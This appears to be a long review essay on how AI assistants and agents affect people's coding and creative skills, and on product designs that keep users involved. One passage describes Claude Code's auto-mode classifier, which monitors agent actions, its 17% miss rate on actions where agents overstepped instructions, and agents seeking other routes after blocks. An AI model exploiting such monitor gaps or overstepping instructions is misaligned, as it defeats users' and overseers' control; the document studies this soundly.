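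Hale (2026), in *'AI is changing what it means to be a software developer'*, reports a study in which junior developers feared for their long-term careers. A junior developer could have this fear even while her skills are improving, because it also depends on how many developers she expects companies to want. However, Wu and colleagues found that developers who had a harder time supervising agents tended to doubt themselves more as well as worry more about demand for their jobs.

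### How well people judge themselves

People seem to judge their understanding fairly well when the work is in front of them. Before Oertel and colleagues revealed that they were studying comprehension, participants rated how well they understood the code they had just produced. Each extra point on the five-point scale was associated with about 20% less time per planted error. The students who built zic-zac-zoe with an agent also rated their understanding lower than the chatbot users did, and they did understand less.

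Users are less good at noticing what AI has changed. Only 12 of the 33 participants who rated their code in the planted-error experiment said they understood their handwritten code better than the code they had written with the assistant. Eighteen gave both the same rating, often the maximum, which left no room to record a small difference. After learning the purpose of the study, all of them agreed that they generally understand AI-generated code less well, though some may have said so because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it. One participant found the unfamiliar program easier to follow than their own AI-generated code and thought this was because a human had written it, but AI had written both.

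People often misjudge how what happened compares with what would have happened otherwise. In METR's experiment in early 2025, developers believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. The Turkish students with the plain chatbot didn't realise they had learned less, and programmers who missed silent defects were nearly as confident as those who fixed them. It is at least as hard for a developer to judge whether an agent has weakened her skills, because she has to compare them with what they would have been without it.

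Worry about losing skills can also lead people to protect them. Suppose one developer fears that she is getting rusty and writes code by hand every Friday, while her colleague delegates everything and feels fine. In a survey, she would appear to be the one with a problem, although he has probably lost more practice. To check whether such worries are accurate, researchers could ask developers each year how much they think their unassisted ability has changed, then compare the answers with their scores on repeated unassisted tests.

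## Evidence from writing, art and design

The evidence on creative skill is thinner than the evidence on coding, and easier to misread, because a story or a painting has no correct answer and judges can reasonably disagree about it. Researchers can test a programmer without AI by running her code or counting the planted errors she finds. In the two main experiments on creative work, people who had used AI for ideas or answers later did about as well alone as people who had never had it, but people who had received AI coaching did worse. Former AI users' ideas may also stay more alike, though that is a different problem from being less able to come up with ideas.

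### Quality, originality and variety

A piece of work can be good without being original, as many well-made birthday cards are. Variety differs from both quality and originality because it describes a set of pieces rather than a single piece.

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found that writers who were allowed to get story ideas from a language model wrote stories that were more creative but more like one another. Suppose ten writers ask the same chatbot for a plot, and each gets some version of a lighthouse keeper who collects lost letters. Each story may be better and more unusual than the writer would have managed alone, and may impress a reader who sees only that one, but a reader who sees all ten will find them repetitive.

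Style can also converge while content stays the same. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) studied more than 880,000 texts and found that language models kept the core content of the writing they polished but reduced the variation in its complexity by 21% to 50%, depending on the dataset and model.

A fall in variety can make the best work worse even as the average improves. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* describes four studies, of tasks such as short stories and humour, in which AI raised average quality but led to fewer breakthroughs. In an invented example, a thousand writers produce stories that score 50 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best story should get about 82. With AI, the average rises to 55 and the standard deviation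 falls to 7, so the best story gets only about 78. That change would help a company that needs a thousand decent product descriptions but hurt a publisher looking for one great novel.

None of these results measures skill, because the writers had AI while they worked. A test without AI is easiest to score when the writing has agreed rules, as in Lira and colleagues' cover-letter experiment. Researchers who study creativity more generally tend to use short puzzles and idea-listing tasks, which they can score consistently but which are very different from writing a novel.

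### Coaching, direct answers and no help

Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, ran two experiments with 1,100 people in the US and UK. In each, they randomly assigned participants to get direct answers from GPT-4o, get coach-like guidance from it, or work without help. Participants did three practice rounds, played the video game Snake for a minute as a distraction, and then worked alone.

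One experiment tested divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas, by giving 460 participants two minutes to list creative uses for an everyday object, such as a tyre or a bottle. The direct-answer group saw seven AI-suggested uses, while the coached group saw seven strategies based on SCAMPER, a brainstorming checklist with prompts such as "combine" and "adapt". A language model trained on human ratings scored each idea for originality from 1 to 5.

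The suggested uses averaged 3.25, nearly half a point more than the ideas people in that group submitted. Yet the group was no more original during practice than the people without AI. Participants could have copied all seven suggestions but submitted only about five ideas per object, so they hadn't simply delegated the task. They may not have recognised how good the suggestions were, or may have preferred to think of their own.

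When everyone worked alone on a new object, the coached group's ideas were less original than those of the group that had never had AI (p = 0.009). The coached group's ideas were also more alike, both within each person's set (p = 0.017) and across the group. The direct-answer group did not differ significantly from the no-AI group in originality or variety. All three groups came up with about the same number of ideas.

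The other experiment tested convergent thinking, or narrowing the possibilities to one good answer. Its 640 participants had a minute to find a word that connects three others. For "shelf", "log" and "worm", the answer is "book". The direct-answer group saw GPT-4o's solution. The coached group saw words associated with each of the three, along with encouragement to make the connection themselves.

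The direct-answer group solved more puzzles while it had the solutions. On two puzzles without help, its accuracy did not differ significantly from the no-AI group's (p = 0.682). The coached group's accuracy was 10.6 percentage points lower than the no-AI group's (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6 points). The published statistics seem to treat each person's two answers as independent, which would make this result look somewhat more certain than it is.

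In both experiments, the coached group did worse without AI than people who had never had it. The coached group also scored lower than people who had received direct answers, but this difference was not statistically significant in either experiment (p = 0.126 for originality and 0.064 for the word puzzles), though Kumar and colleagues describe the puzzle gap as a finding. The two results are only a hint that coaching is worse than giving people the answer.

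This "coach" was also poor. It was a block of text that appeared five seconds into each round, and participants couldn't reply to it or ask questions. Reading it took time that the no-AI group spent practising. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the coached participants may have been tired by the final round, or may have come to depend on the guidance. The participants might also have been trying to apply a checklist they only partly remembered while short of time. On the word puzzles, the coached group's confidence in their own creativity fell more than twice as much as the no-AI group's. By contrast, the tutor chatbot in the Turkish mathematics trial, which gave hints prepared for each problem, did not lower exam results.

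The paper concludes that AI help boosted performance while people had it and may have hindered them afterwards. The boost is clear only for the word puzzles, and the later harm is clear only for coaching. Each experiment took 12 minutes or less, which may be long enough to distract or discourage people but is too short for a skill to decay.

### A week with ChatGPT

In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) brought 61 students from 31 academic subjects into a laboratory on seven consecutive days. Everyone worked without ChatGPT on the first and last days. On the five days in between, 31 of the students could use it and the other 30 could not. A month later, the students did one more task without it.

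Each day, the students spent three minutes listing uses for an object and then, with no time limit, proposed a solution to a product problem, such as new functions for virtual-reality glasses. They produced 3,302 ideas and 427 solutions. Judges who didn't know which students had used ChatGPT rated the work. A student's novelty score was the sum of the ratings for all their ideas, so a student with many ordinary ideas could score higher than one with a single brilliant idea.

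Liu, Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to measure how similar the students' ideas were in meaning, with higher scores for more similar ideas.

| Listing uses for an object | Novelty, never had ChatGPT | Novelty, ChatGPT group | Similarity, never had ChatGPT | Similarity, ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, everyone alone | 7.5 | 8.8 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Day 2, first day with ChatGPT | 30.8 | 41.6 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
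| Day 6, last day with ChatGPT | 14.8 | 39.8 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Day 7, everyone alone | 13.0 | 17.6 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Day 30, everyone alone | 2.4 | 2.6 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The object changed from day to day, so the comparison that matters is between the two groups on the same day. (The novelty scores for day 30 also seem to be on a different scale.)

The ChatGPT group's large advantage in novelty disappeared when the students lost access to ChatGPT. Five days of seeing its answers apparently taught them little about producing such answers themselves, whereas the people who saw a single well-written cover letter did learn from it.

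But the former ChatGPT users had not become worse than the students who never had it. On day 7, they scored somewhat higher for novelty, though not quite significantly (p = 0.053), and their solutions to the product problem were significantly more useful (p = 0.021). For day 30, the paper's text reports no significant difference in novelty, but one of its tables shows a significant advantage for the former ChatGPT users (p = 0.038). Neither result suggests that they had lost any ability.

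Even so, the abstract says that ChatGPT "boxes human creative capability in the long run". *Does AI Undermine Human Creativity?*, by birolbaskan, points out that the experiment went viral because of a much stronger claim, that people who had used ChatGPT for writing or brainstorming in the past six months might have suffered permanent damage. The experiment found no such damage.

On day 30, the former ChatGPT users' ideas were still more alike than the other group's (0.39 against 0.33). This gap of 0.06 was smaller than the gaps of 0.09 to 0.16 measured while they had ChatGPT, but some of the effect seems to have lasted more than three weeks after they stopped using it.

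The day-30 result comes from one task about a sponge. Each student's ideas appear in many of the compared pairs, so the pairs from these 61 students provide much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated pairs would. Students in both groups could also have used ChatGPT in their own time during those weeks.

If the similarity is real, it may come from something the students learned. Someone who has seen ChatGPT suggest turning five different objects into garden planters may think of a planter when asked about a sponge, and so may everyone else in the group. Their answers could become more alike without any of them having fewer ideas. On day 30, the former ChatGPT users' lists covered slightly more kinds of use than the other group's (5.4 against 4.3), though the paper reports that the difference was not significant.

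The two experiments gave conflicting results on what causes lasting similarity. In the one by Kumar and colleagues, people who had seen the AI's strategies later produced more similar ideas, but people who had seen its ideas did not. Five days of use may leave a habit that three short rounds don't, or one of the results may be due to chance.

### Whether similar work means lost skill

Analyses that combine many studies confirm that AI makes people's work more alike, but not that it makes people less creative. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies. People who worked with AI produced more similar work than people who didn't, especially when the task was to solve a defined problem rather than list as many ideas as possible. A conference version of the analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026),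 reports an effect size of d = 0.334. Roughly, this means that a random result from the AI users would show more similarity than a random result from the others about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

Part of the reason is that different models give similar answers. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. A single chatbot did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but the chatbots' answers were much more alike than the people's. Users who switch to another chatbot to stand out may therefore gain less than they expect.

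De Rooij and Biskjaer told Dolan that "our findings do not show that using AI reduces creativity". Most of the studies they combined compared people using AI with people working alone, so they measured what people and AI produced together. A few also tested people on a new task after they had used AI, and their ideas still seemed more alike. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. Even if it holds up, it concerns how similar people's ideas are, and excellent writers can have very similar ideas.

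*AI与人* (刘, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, summarises a study of some 419,000 academic papers that reported a lasting "creative scar". After ChatGPT's release, authors published more papers each, and their papers became more similar in content and style.

A scar would be an effect that lasts after people stop using ChatGPT, but authors could keep using it throughout the later period. The growing similarity between papers may simply show that more of them did. Papers can also become more alike because scientists move into the same fashionable subjects, even if they write every word themselves. To find a scar in publication records, researchers would need to identify authors who had used AI heavily and then stopped, and compare their later papers with those of authors who never used it. The study supports a claim about published science, but it provides very little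 evidence of what scientists could write without AI.

### What painters hand over and what they keep

Unlike people assigned a tool in an experiment, professionals choose where to use one. In *Where Does the Human End?*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 Chinese digital painters once a year from 2021 to 2025. When the study began, eleven were professionals working for game studios, publishers or design firms, and six were hobbyists. Fourteen took part in the final year.

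In 2021, many of the painters saw AI image tools as a toy. A year later, AI pictures were all over social media, and many called them garbage or soulless collages. One objected that AI had never observed a forest and could only work out what a forest statistically looks like. Painters also worried that companies were training models on their work without permission.

From 2023, several began using AI for reference images, colour schemes, backgrounds, rough sketches and drafts to show clients. They still made the final selection and corrections themselves, kept their recognisable style, and remained responsible for what they delivered.

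The professionals mostly attributed this to deadlines, colleagues and clients. One had felt cornered when colleagues kept posting AI drafts in the group chat. Two years later, the same person said that AI could make a picture in a minute that took ten days by hand, and still thought the handmade version was better, "but that doesn't matter". Another said that a client had asked about AI sketches as if they were already standard. Hobbyists could more easily refuse to use AI because they had no clients to satisfy.

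The painters chose which work to keep doing themselves based more on whether the picture still felt like theirs. One professional used AI for backgrounds and rough layouts but never for a character's face, because then "I'm just approving someone else's work instead of drawing". This resembles Bainbridge's account of operators who end up monitoring a process they used to control.

Painters disagreed about which stage was essential. One hobbyist saw the sketch as the start of the drawing and always did it by hand, then let AI fill in the base colours before correcting the result and finishing the details. A professional instead had AI turn a general idea into a rough sketch, and used it in discussions to find out what the client wanted.

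The hobbyist had the AI do the colouring because "coloring is where I always got stuck". This is a sensible way to finish more pictures, but it also removes practice at the painter's weakest skill. Someone who divides work this way could keep their existing skills without ever acquiring the one they lack. Correcting the AI's colours may teach them something, as debugging did for the programmers learning Trio, but nobody has tested this.

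By 2025, five of the 14 remaining painters reported lower pay, fewer opportunities or unemployment, and six were tired of how polished and similar AI pictures looked. A concept artist who once made one drawing a week now made three or four a day for about the same money, while clients asked for more revisions. An artist working at that pace gets plenty of practice selecting and correcting pictures, but presumably much less practice drawing them.

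A design student who had once dismissed AI images as "visual gibberish" had spent years practising composition, colour and line, and no longer knew what he could contribute. He was describing a fall in the value of his skills, which may have been as good as ever. Interviews alone can't show whether skills have declined. Meng and colleagues could have learned more by also collecting one picture a year that each painter made without AI and asking judges to compare the pictures without knowing their dates.

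### Writers and designers

In *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) looked for AI-generated writing in the dissertations of nearly all US science and engineering PhD graduates since 2019. They found none before 2023, but by 2026 it appeared in 29% of dissertations. Fewer than 5% of that year's dissertations disclosed any AI use.

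AI writing was more common among students from non-English-speaking countries, which suggests that some students use AI to help with their English but do the science themselves. It was also more common in lower-ranked programmes. Graduates who used it were less likely than others from the same programme and year to go into academic research, and more likely to go into industry.

Gross and colleagues infer that AI is replacing some of the work through which scientists develop expertise. They may well be right, since many researchers work out what they think by writing. But students who have already decided to leave academia have less reason to practise academic writing, and this would produce the same pattern without any loss of ability. A passage of AI text also does not show whether the student asked AI to write a whole chapter or to smooth the English in a finished draft.

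*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Jaques, 2026) reports that language models significantly changed the meaning of human-written essays even when instructed to make only grammar edits. In a separate experiment in which people wrote essays, extensive use of AI led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on the question they were supposed to answer. Heavy users were also more likely to say that their essays were less creative and not in their own voice.

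So these writers could tell that the essay no longer sounded like them. A change of meaning is harder to notice, like a bug that produces no error message. The sentence is still grammatical, and only someone who remembers what they meant to argue will see that the argument has changed. Writers who drafted the essay themselves have a good chance of noticing, but those who also delegated the draft may have no earlier version to compare it with, even in memory.

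Evidence on designers is more reassuring, though it covers only brief use. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people design with a generative AI tool in one session and without it in another, and tested their creative thinking after each. Short-term use had no broad effect on the test results. Divergent thinking increased among people who were new to generative AI, compared with people who had used it before. A new tool may be briefly stimulating, or regular users may have already gained whatever benefit it offers. The difference could also be due to chance, since comparing enough subgroups will usually produce one.

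### Agents that produce finished work

Nearly all of this evidence concerns chat assistants and image generators. Kumar and colleagues showed people a fixed list, and the students with ChatGPT still had to ask for ideas and hand in their own answers. The painters could get a whole picture from one prompt, which is closer to delegation, but they usually used it within a process they controlled. An agent that turns a short brief into a finished film would also write the script, choose the shots and edit them together.

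None of these studies gave people an agent of that kind and then tested what they could do without it. Such a test may exist, but in May 2026 *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis* (Gupta and Shabista, 2026) still presented the idea that AI erodes creative ability as a hypothesis, and proposed ways to measure it. By analogy with coding agents, a creative agent might take away more practice than a chatbot does, because the user no longer makes the sketch or the first draft.

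The user of such an agent mainly writes the brief and chooses among the results, so it matters how well people choose. After listing uses for an object, the students in the seven-day experiment picked the idea they thought was their most creative. Those with ChatGPT had better ideas to choose from but were generally no better at identifying the best one. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, the participants who ignored more original suggestions may have had the same difficulty.

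Someone who commissions a film from an agent every week will get a lot of practice at choosing. Whether this improves their judgement probably depends on finding out which choices were bad. The programmers who missed silent defects got better after they saw how their code had performed. But nothing fails when a film is dull, so its maker may never learn that another version would have been better.

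## How product design raises or lowers user involvement

How much people think while they use an agent depends partly on its designers, who decide what it does without asking, when it stops and what it shows. In studies, some designs have made users more active or helped them catch more of an AI's errors. The evidence that these designs also help users learn is much weaker.

### The default level of autonomy

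Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic then made auto mode, in which an automated check replaces most permission requests, the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In October, it said it would do the same in most Claude apps. Users who had already chosen a different default kept it, though some got a one-time invitation to switch.

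Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode checks the agent's actions. The agent can read and search files freely. It can also edit files in the project folder, because the user can inspect and undo those edits later. A separate AI model, the classifier, reviews most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

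The classifier checks whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it, but not whether the work is correct. It doesn't review the agent's script that swaps days and months in the temperature data, because the agent writes the script inside the project folder. It would also rightly allow the command that runs the script, because the command is harmless.

The argument for the new default is that a permission request protects nobody if the user approves it without reading. Users approve nearly every request, and the automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than Anthropic's paid testers refused. About 62% of users had also avoided requests at some point, either by bypassing permission checks altogether or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands.

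The check also missed 17% of the 52 real actions Anthropic tested it on, in all of which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action, and it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves.

Reducing permission requests may have another drawback, because the requests also give users a chance to follow the work. If the researcher has to approve a command that prints the first rows of each spreadsheet, she might look at those rows and notice a −999.

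Anthropic's announcement compares auto mode with manual approval on blocked commands and harmful actions, and reports how much work users produced, but not how well they understood it. Auto mode could reduce that understanding only slightly, since people who approve requests by reflex presumably learn little from them. We can't tell from the approval rate, because it doesn't show who read the requests. Researchers could measure the effect by randomly assigning people to manual or auto mode for the same task, then asking them to explain the program, extend it and find planted errors.

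Auto mode may also increase the amount of work users have to understand. Among business customers that adopted it, people using auto mode shipped about 25% more pull requests, though this may be because the most productive developers switched first. Someone who ships more code has more to keep track of, even if she reviews each change as carefully as before. The self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight in auto mode, and finished pull requests are ready for review by morning. Its engineers can't follow the work as it happens, so their understanding depends on the plan and the final review.

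OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, offers a similar range of modes, including one with automated review and one with full access. In 2025, its standard setting for projects under version control let it edit files and run commands inside the project folder without asking. A sandbox, or restricted environment, kept it from changing other folders or using the internet without permission. OpenAI relied on the sandbox where Anthropic now relies on a classifier, but with either default, a user can receive a finished change to her program without having approved any of the steps.

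### Planning before the agent starts

A planning interface prompts users to think when changing course would waste the least work. Plans seem to get users' attention, since Claude Code users reject them far more often than permission requests.

Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent, proposes a list of steps that the user can edit, accept or ask it to redo. The user can also take over the browser while the agent works. *Magentic-UI* (2025) estimates how much user help improves the agent's results by having an AI model play the user on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of research and browsing questions. The agent completed 30.3% of the tasks alone and 51.9% with a simulated user that had a human-written plan for each task.

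The agent asked for help in only 10% of the tasks, so a little advice seems to help a lot. But the simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, so better steering doesn't account for the whole gain. Real users, unlike simulated ones, can also get bored or stop reading. Of the 12 real people who tried the system, only five said they would like to use it frequently. They often edited the plan to add their own preferences, but one said that watching the agent the whole time "defeats the whole purpose".

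*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) reports a larger experiment in which 248 people used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm or paying off a credit card. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could check and correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Being involved in these ways made the work more demanding but did not significantly affect how much people said they trusted the agent.

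In the experiment, people's trust in a plan matched its quality only half the time. Someone who trusted all six of the agent's plans would have done equally well, because three were flawed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that involving users in planning doesn't lead to appropriate trust. A flawed plan can look sensible, and the option to edit it doesn't help users who can't see what is wrong.

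*Cocoa* (2024) describes a system of the same name in which the user and an AI agent share an editable plan. Each step belongs to either the agent or the user, and the user can correct the result of one step before the next begins. Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa and a chat version of the same agent on open questions from their own projects. They spent 34% of the session passively inspecting output with Cocoa, compared with 54% with the chat version. They spent 15% of the session working on the agent's results with Cocoa, compared with 3% asking for edits in the chat version. They rated Cocoa easier to steer and about as easy to use, but no more useful overall.

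Yet most participants gave every step to the agent, including the higher-level thinking that Cocoa assigned to participants by default. In an earlier study for the same project, researchers had said they preferred to do such work themselves. Some participants were curious about what the agent could do, and one said there wasn't enough time to do the steps without it. People with deadlines at work might make the same choice.

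Developers have also built their own planning tools, which can increase or reduce the thinking they do. In the Reddit threads that Park and colleagues studied, one developer used a command called "grill-me", which makes the agent ask questions until the task is fully clear. If the agent asked the researcher how each station writes its dates, she would have to find out, and the defect might never occur. Another developer had one agent write the plan and a second criticise it until the two agreed. This may produce a better plan, but the developer doesn't have to think about the questions the agents settle.

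### Permission requests for the actions that matter

A designer can also keep permission requests but make them rarer. Magentic-UI sorts actions by whether the user could undo them. Scrolling a page never needs approval, and uploading a file always does. Clicking a button might be harmless or might place an order, so an AI model decides whether a click needs approval.

This requires less of the user than approving everything and should make each request more worth reading. But people disagree about which actions should need approval. Half of the 12 participants thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping basket, while two preferred more requests than were strictly needed. Participants generally wanted to approve payments. Several also asked for an option besides yes and no, to tell the agent what to do instead.

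A tool that asks for approval only before actions the user can't undo can prevent damage without keeping the user informed. For example, a line of code that decides how to read a date is easy to undo, so the tool would never ask about it. To keep users informed, it would have to stop at decisions that affect the result, even if no single action is dangerous.

### Progress displays

Most agents show their progress as a running list of actions, which takes a lot of reading. When researchers added a checklist to Magentic-UI's display, people found errors faster but were no better at finding them.

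*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) gave developers a map of the project beside the chat. The map divides the program into parts by function, and labelled arrows show how the parts work together. A part blinks while the agent works on it and stays highlighted after a change. Users can open a part to read more about it or request a change there.

Sixteen developers, half of them with the map, used a coding agent to add three features, each building on the last, to a program that turns plain text into web pages. Everyone passed all the tests within the 15 minutes allowed for each task, and those who finished early spent the remaining time inspecting the code. Even so, neither group understood much of what it had just built. On the main part of a comprehension test, the typical developer's total score was 6 out of 16 with the map and 5.5 without it.

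Each group earned 44 points, but the map group earned 37 of them for knowing how parts of the program related to each other, and the other group earned 27 that way. The developers without the map knew more about exactly where things were in the code. Chou and colleagues see this as a difference in what people understood, but participants could look at their interface during the test, so some of the map users may have read the relationships from the screen.

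Task times are better evidence that the map helped. All the developers without it took longer on the later tasks than on the first, typically by about four and a half minutes, while those with it kept a steady pace. Perhaps the map let them reuse what they had learned about the program instead of working it out again. The study had only eight people in each group, so the result needs repeating.

All eight people who used the map admitted that they still accepted some changes without really checking them. The map highlighted changed parts after 19 of their requests, but they looked into one of those parts before their next request only nine times.

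### Review and cognitive forcing functions

Reviewers usually read a diff, which doesn't show how the changes affect the rest of the program. *Rasoi* (2026) presents a tool that compares diagrams of the program before and after the agent's work. Twelve developers used it for a week, and it helped them check whether changes had stayed within scope and notice unexpected side effects. But the coding agent draws the diagrams itself, so they could repeat its mistakes. Its diagram of the temperature script, for example, would probably show a step called "standardise dates", which matches the agent's interpretation of the code.

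Better displays make checking easier, while cognitive forcing functions make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three such functions in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants saw pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one of similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions but identified the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. In the simple designs, people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to make their own choice first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it, depending on the version.

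When the AI was wrong, people removed the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time with the simple designs and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. They followed its complete suggestion, including the replacement ingredient, 30% of the time with the simple designs and 26% with the forcing designs, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the same questions, people identified the right ingredient 49% of the time without any AI, compared with 27% with the forcing designs and 8% with the simple ones.

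The forcing designs didn't improve results across all the questions. People may have caught more bad suggestions but also rejected some good ones. They also rated these designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they trusted and liked least.

Choosing a food is much simpler than reviewing a program, so the effect may differ in size for coding agents. A forcing function for agents would also have to ask about something the agent could have got wrong. The researcher might correctly predict that her merged table will have 4,380 rows, see that number and accept the table without noticing the swapped dates. She would be more likely to notice the swap if the tool asked her what date the first reading from each station should have.

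### Explanations that require an answer

Agents readily explain their work, but users may not think about the explanations. In the experiment with AI-written assertions, explanations did not improve programmers' accuracy. A tool can require more thought from users by having them supply part of the explanation.

*Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared seven ways of getting students to engage with AI-generated code with simply showing them the code and an explanation. The seven included retyping the code, putting scrambled lines in order, finding errors the AI had deliberately inserted, and answering questions. In the first experiment, 82 students each practised with one method and then wrote similar programs without AI.

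The researchers chose two methods for a second experiment, Lead-and-Reveal and Trace-and-Predict. In Lead-and-Reveal, the AI asks what the next step should be and shows each line only after the student has answered. In Trace-and-Predict, the student sees the code and predicts the values of its variables as it runs. The researchers revised both methods, and 42 other students tried both and the plain explanation.

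| Method | Unassisted score, first experiment | Unassisted score, second experiment | Practice time, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with an explanation | 31.5% | 57.6% | 7 min 51 s |
| Lead-and-Reveal | 58.3% | 55.0% | 14 min 17 s |
| Trace-and-Predict | 54.1% | 64.3% | 20 min 51 s |

Neither experiment found a statistically significant improvement in learning. The first had only about ten students per method, so it could easily have missed a real benefit or produced a large difference by chance. Students using Lead-and-Reveal scored 27 points higher than those given the plain explanation in the first experiment and slightly lower in the second. The second experiment used different tests and revised methods, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but its results give little support to the first finding.

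The plain explanation also took much less time. In the second experiment, students learned about as much from it in 8 minutes as from Lead-and-Reveal in 14. They could have spent the other six minutes writing a program themselves, which might have taught them more than either method.

Kazemitabaar and colleagues conclude that Lead-and-Reveal helped students judge their own ability. Students' confidence correlated significantly with their later scores only with that method (0.26, compared with 0.16 and 0.15 for the others). But the difference is small, and finding that only one correlation is significant doesn't show that the methods differ.

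Some of the students found retyping the code tedious, and one called it "extremely annoying". Retyping didn't seem to help in the Trio experiment either. Students found looking for planted errors significantly more frustrating than reading an explanation, partly because they had no debugging tools. An obstacle is probably worth adding only if overcoming it requires the reasoning the student is supposed to learn.

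### Learning modes and agents that teach

Some products have a separate mode for people who want to learn. In 2025, Anthropic added a learning style to Claude Code in which the agent explains its choices as it works and leaves some short but important pieces of code for the user to write. The same year, OpenAI introduced a study mode for ChatGPT that asks guiding questions, gives hints and checks the user's understanding instead of going straight to the answer. Users have to turn these modes on and can turn them off again.

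Claude Code's learning style leaves part of the work to the user. If the agent left the researcher to write the function that reads dates, she would have to look at the dates. Study mode is closer to the tutor in the Turkish mathematics trial, but that tutor had material prepared for every problem, and the coach-like guidance on creative tasks did more harm than good. Tests of similar tools are therefore a poor substitute for testing these modes.

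A learning mode usually slows the work down. Mehra, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Teach*, propose a system that would teach developers without interrupting them. Their prototype, SHIELD, works alongside Claude Code:

1. For each change, the coding agent records what it did and why, which alternatives it considered and how confident it was.
2. A second agent looks for ideas in that record that the developer may not know, using a running list of what she has already shown she understands.
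3. The system adds a question about the change to a queue, which the developer can answer whenever she likes.
4. If her answer reveals a gap, she gets a short lesson and, afterwards, another question to check that she has learned it.

In one example, the coding agent changes a program so that it waits longer after each failed attempt to send data, with some randomness in the delay. SHIELD then prompts the developer to explain the main idea behind this change. SHIELD should skip ideas that are trivial or that she already knows, because people learn to ignore prompts that appear too often.

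The record of alternatives could also help users catch mistakes. If the agent noted that it had considered two ways of reading 03/04 and chosen one, the researcher might ask about that choice and find the swapped dates. But an agent that never considered the other reading would have no alternative to record. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also warn that an AI's explanation may not match how it reached its answer.

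Mehra and colleagues report promising feedback from coworkers at Accenture but haven't yet tested whether developers learn anything from SHIELD. They think developers should choose when to engage, which makes the system unobtrusive but also easy to ignore. A developer who never opens the queue gets no more practice than she would with an ordinary agent. SHIELD also teaches mainly through questions and lessons, and a developer can explain an idea well without being able to write the code.

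### Why products favour low effort

Designers have good commercial reasons to ask little of users, since a company that slows its agent down for the sake of users' skills risks losing customers to a faster competitor. Most of the students who built zic-zac-zoe preferred the agent to the chatbot, which required them to do the programming. In the second experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 15 of the 42 students said they were reluctant to use Trace-and-Predict, partly because it took so long.

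The usual tests of agents add to this pressure. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that most benchmarks measure whether an agent can produce the right result by itself, not how well it helps a person oversee the work. To run Magentic-UI on standard benchmarks, its developers removed the user and approved every action automatically. Features that help users catch mistakes can't raise an agent's score when it is tested this way.

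Companies have some reason to keep users involved, since a customer who loses data or publishes a wrong result may leave. But this mainly encourages them to prevent visible harm. A developer who slowly loses the ability to program without an agent may depend on the product more, and she is unlikely to blame it for a change she hasn't noticed.

Employers have more reason to care about users' skills, because in a few years they will need people who can supervise agents. But they also want this month's work finished, and a well-trained employee can leave. Schools and universities have the clearest interest in learning, which may be why so many designs that demand effort from users come from education research.

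### Who uses an optional mode

An optional learning mode helps only users who turn it on and leave it on. They are probably more interested in learning than most, so comparing them with everyone else would overstate the mode's benefit. Users who would benefit most may not realise that they need it, just as the Turkish students who used the plain chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less.

Many developers say they sometimes work without an agent for practice, but in a survey about using AI at work, few people said they think critically in order to build their skills. Cocoa assigned work to the researchers using it by default, and they mostly gave it back to the agent.

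Designs that require effort might reach more people, but it is unclear who benefits most. Buçinca and colleagues split participants by how much they enjoyed effortful thinking, and concluded that the forcing designs mostly helped the half who enjoyed it more. But when the AI was wrong, the share who identified the right ingredient rose by nearly the same amount in both halves, from 8% to 29% among those who enjoyed it more and from 9% to 26% among the rest. The gains differed more on the complete decision, where correct answers rose from 2% to 11% in the first group and from 3% to 6% in the second.

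People who enjoyed thinking trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than the simple ones, while the others rated the two about equally. So people who don't seek out mental effort may benefit from it and may mind it less than designers fear, though they probably wouldn't turn on a setting that requires it.

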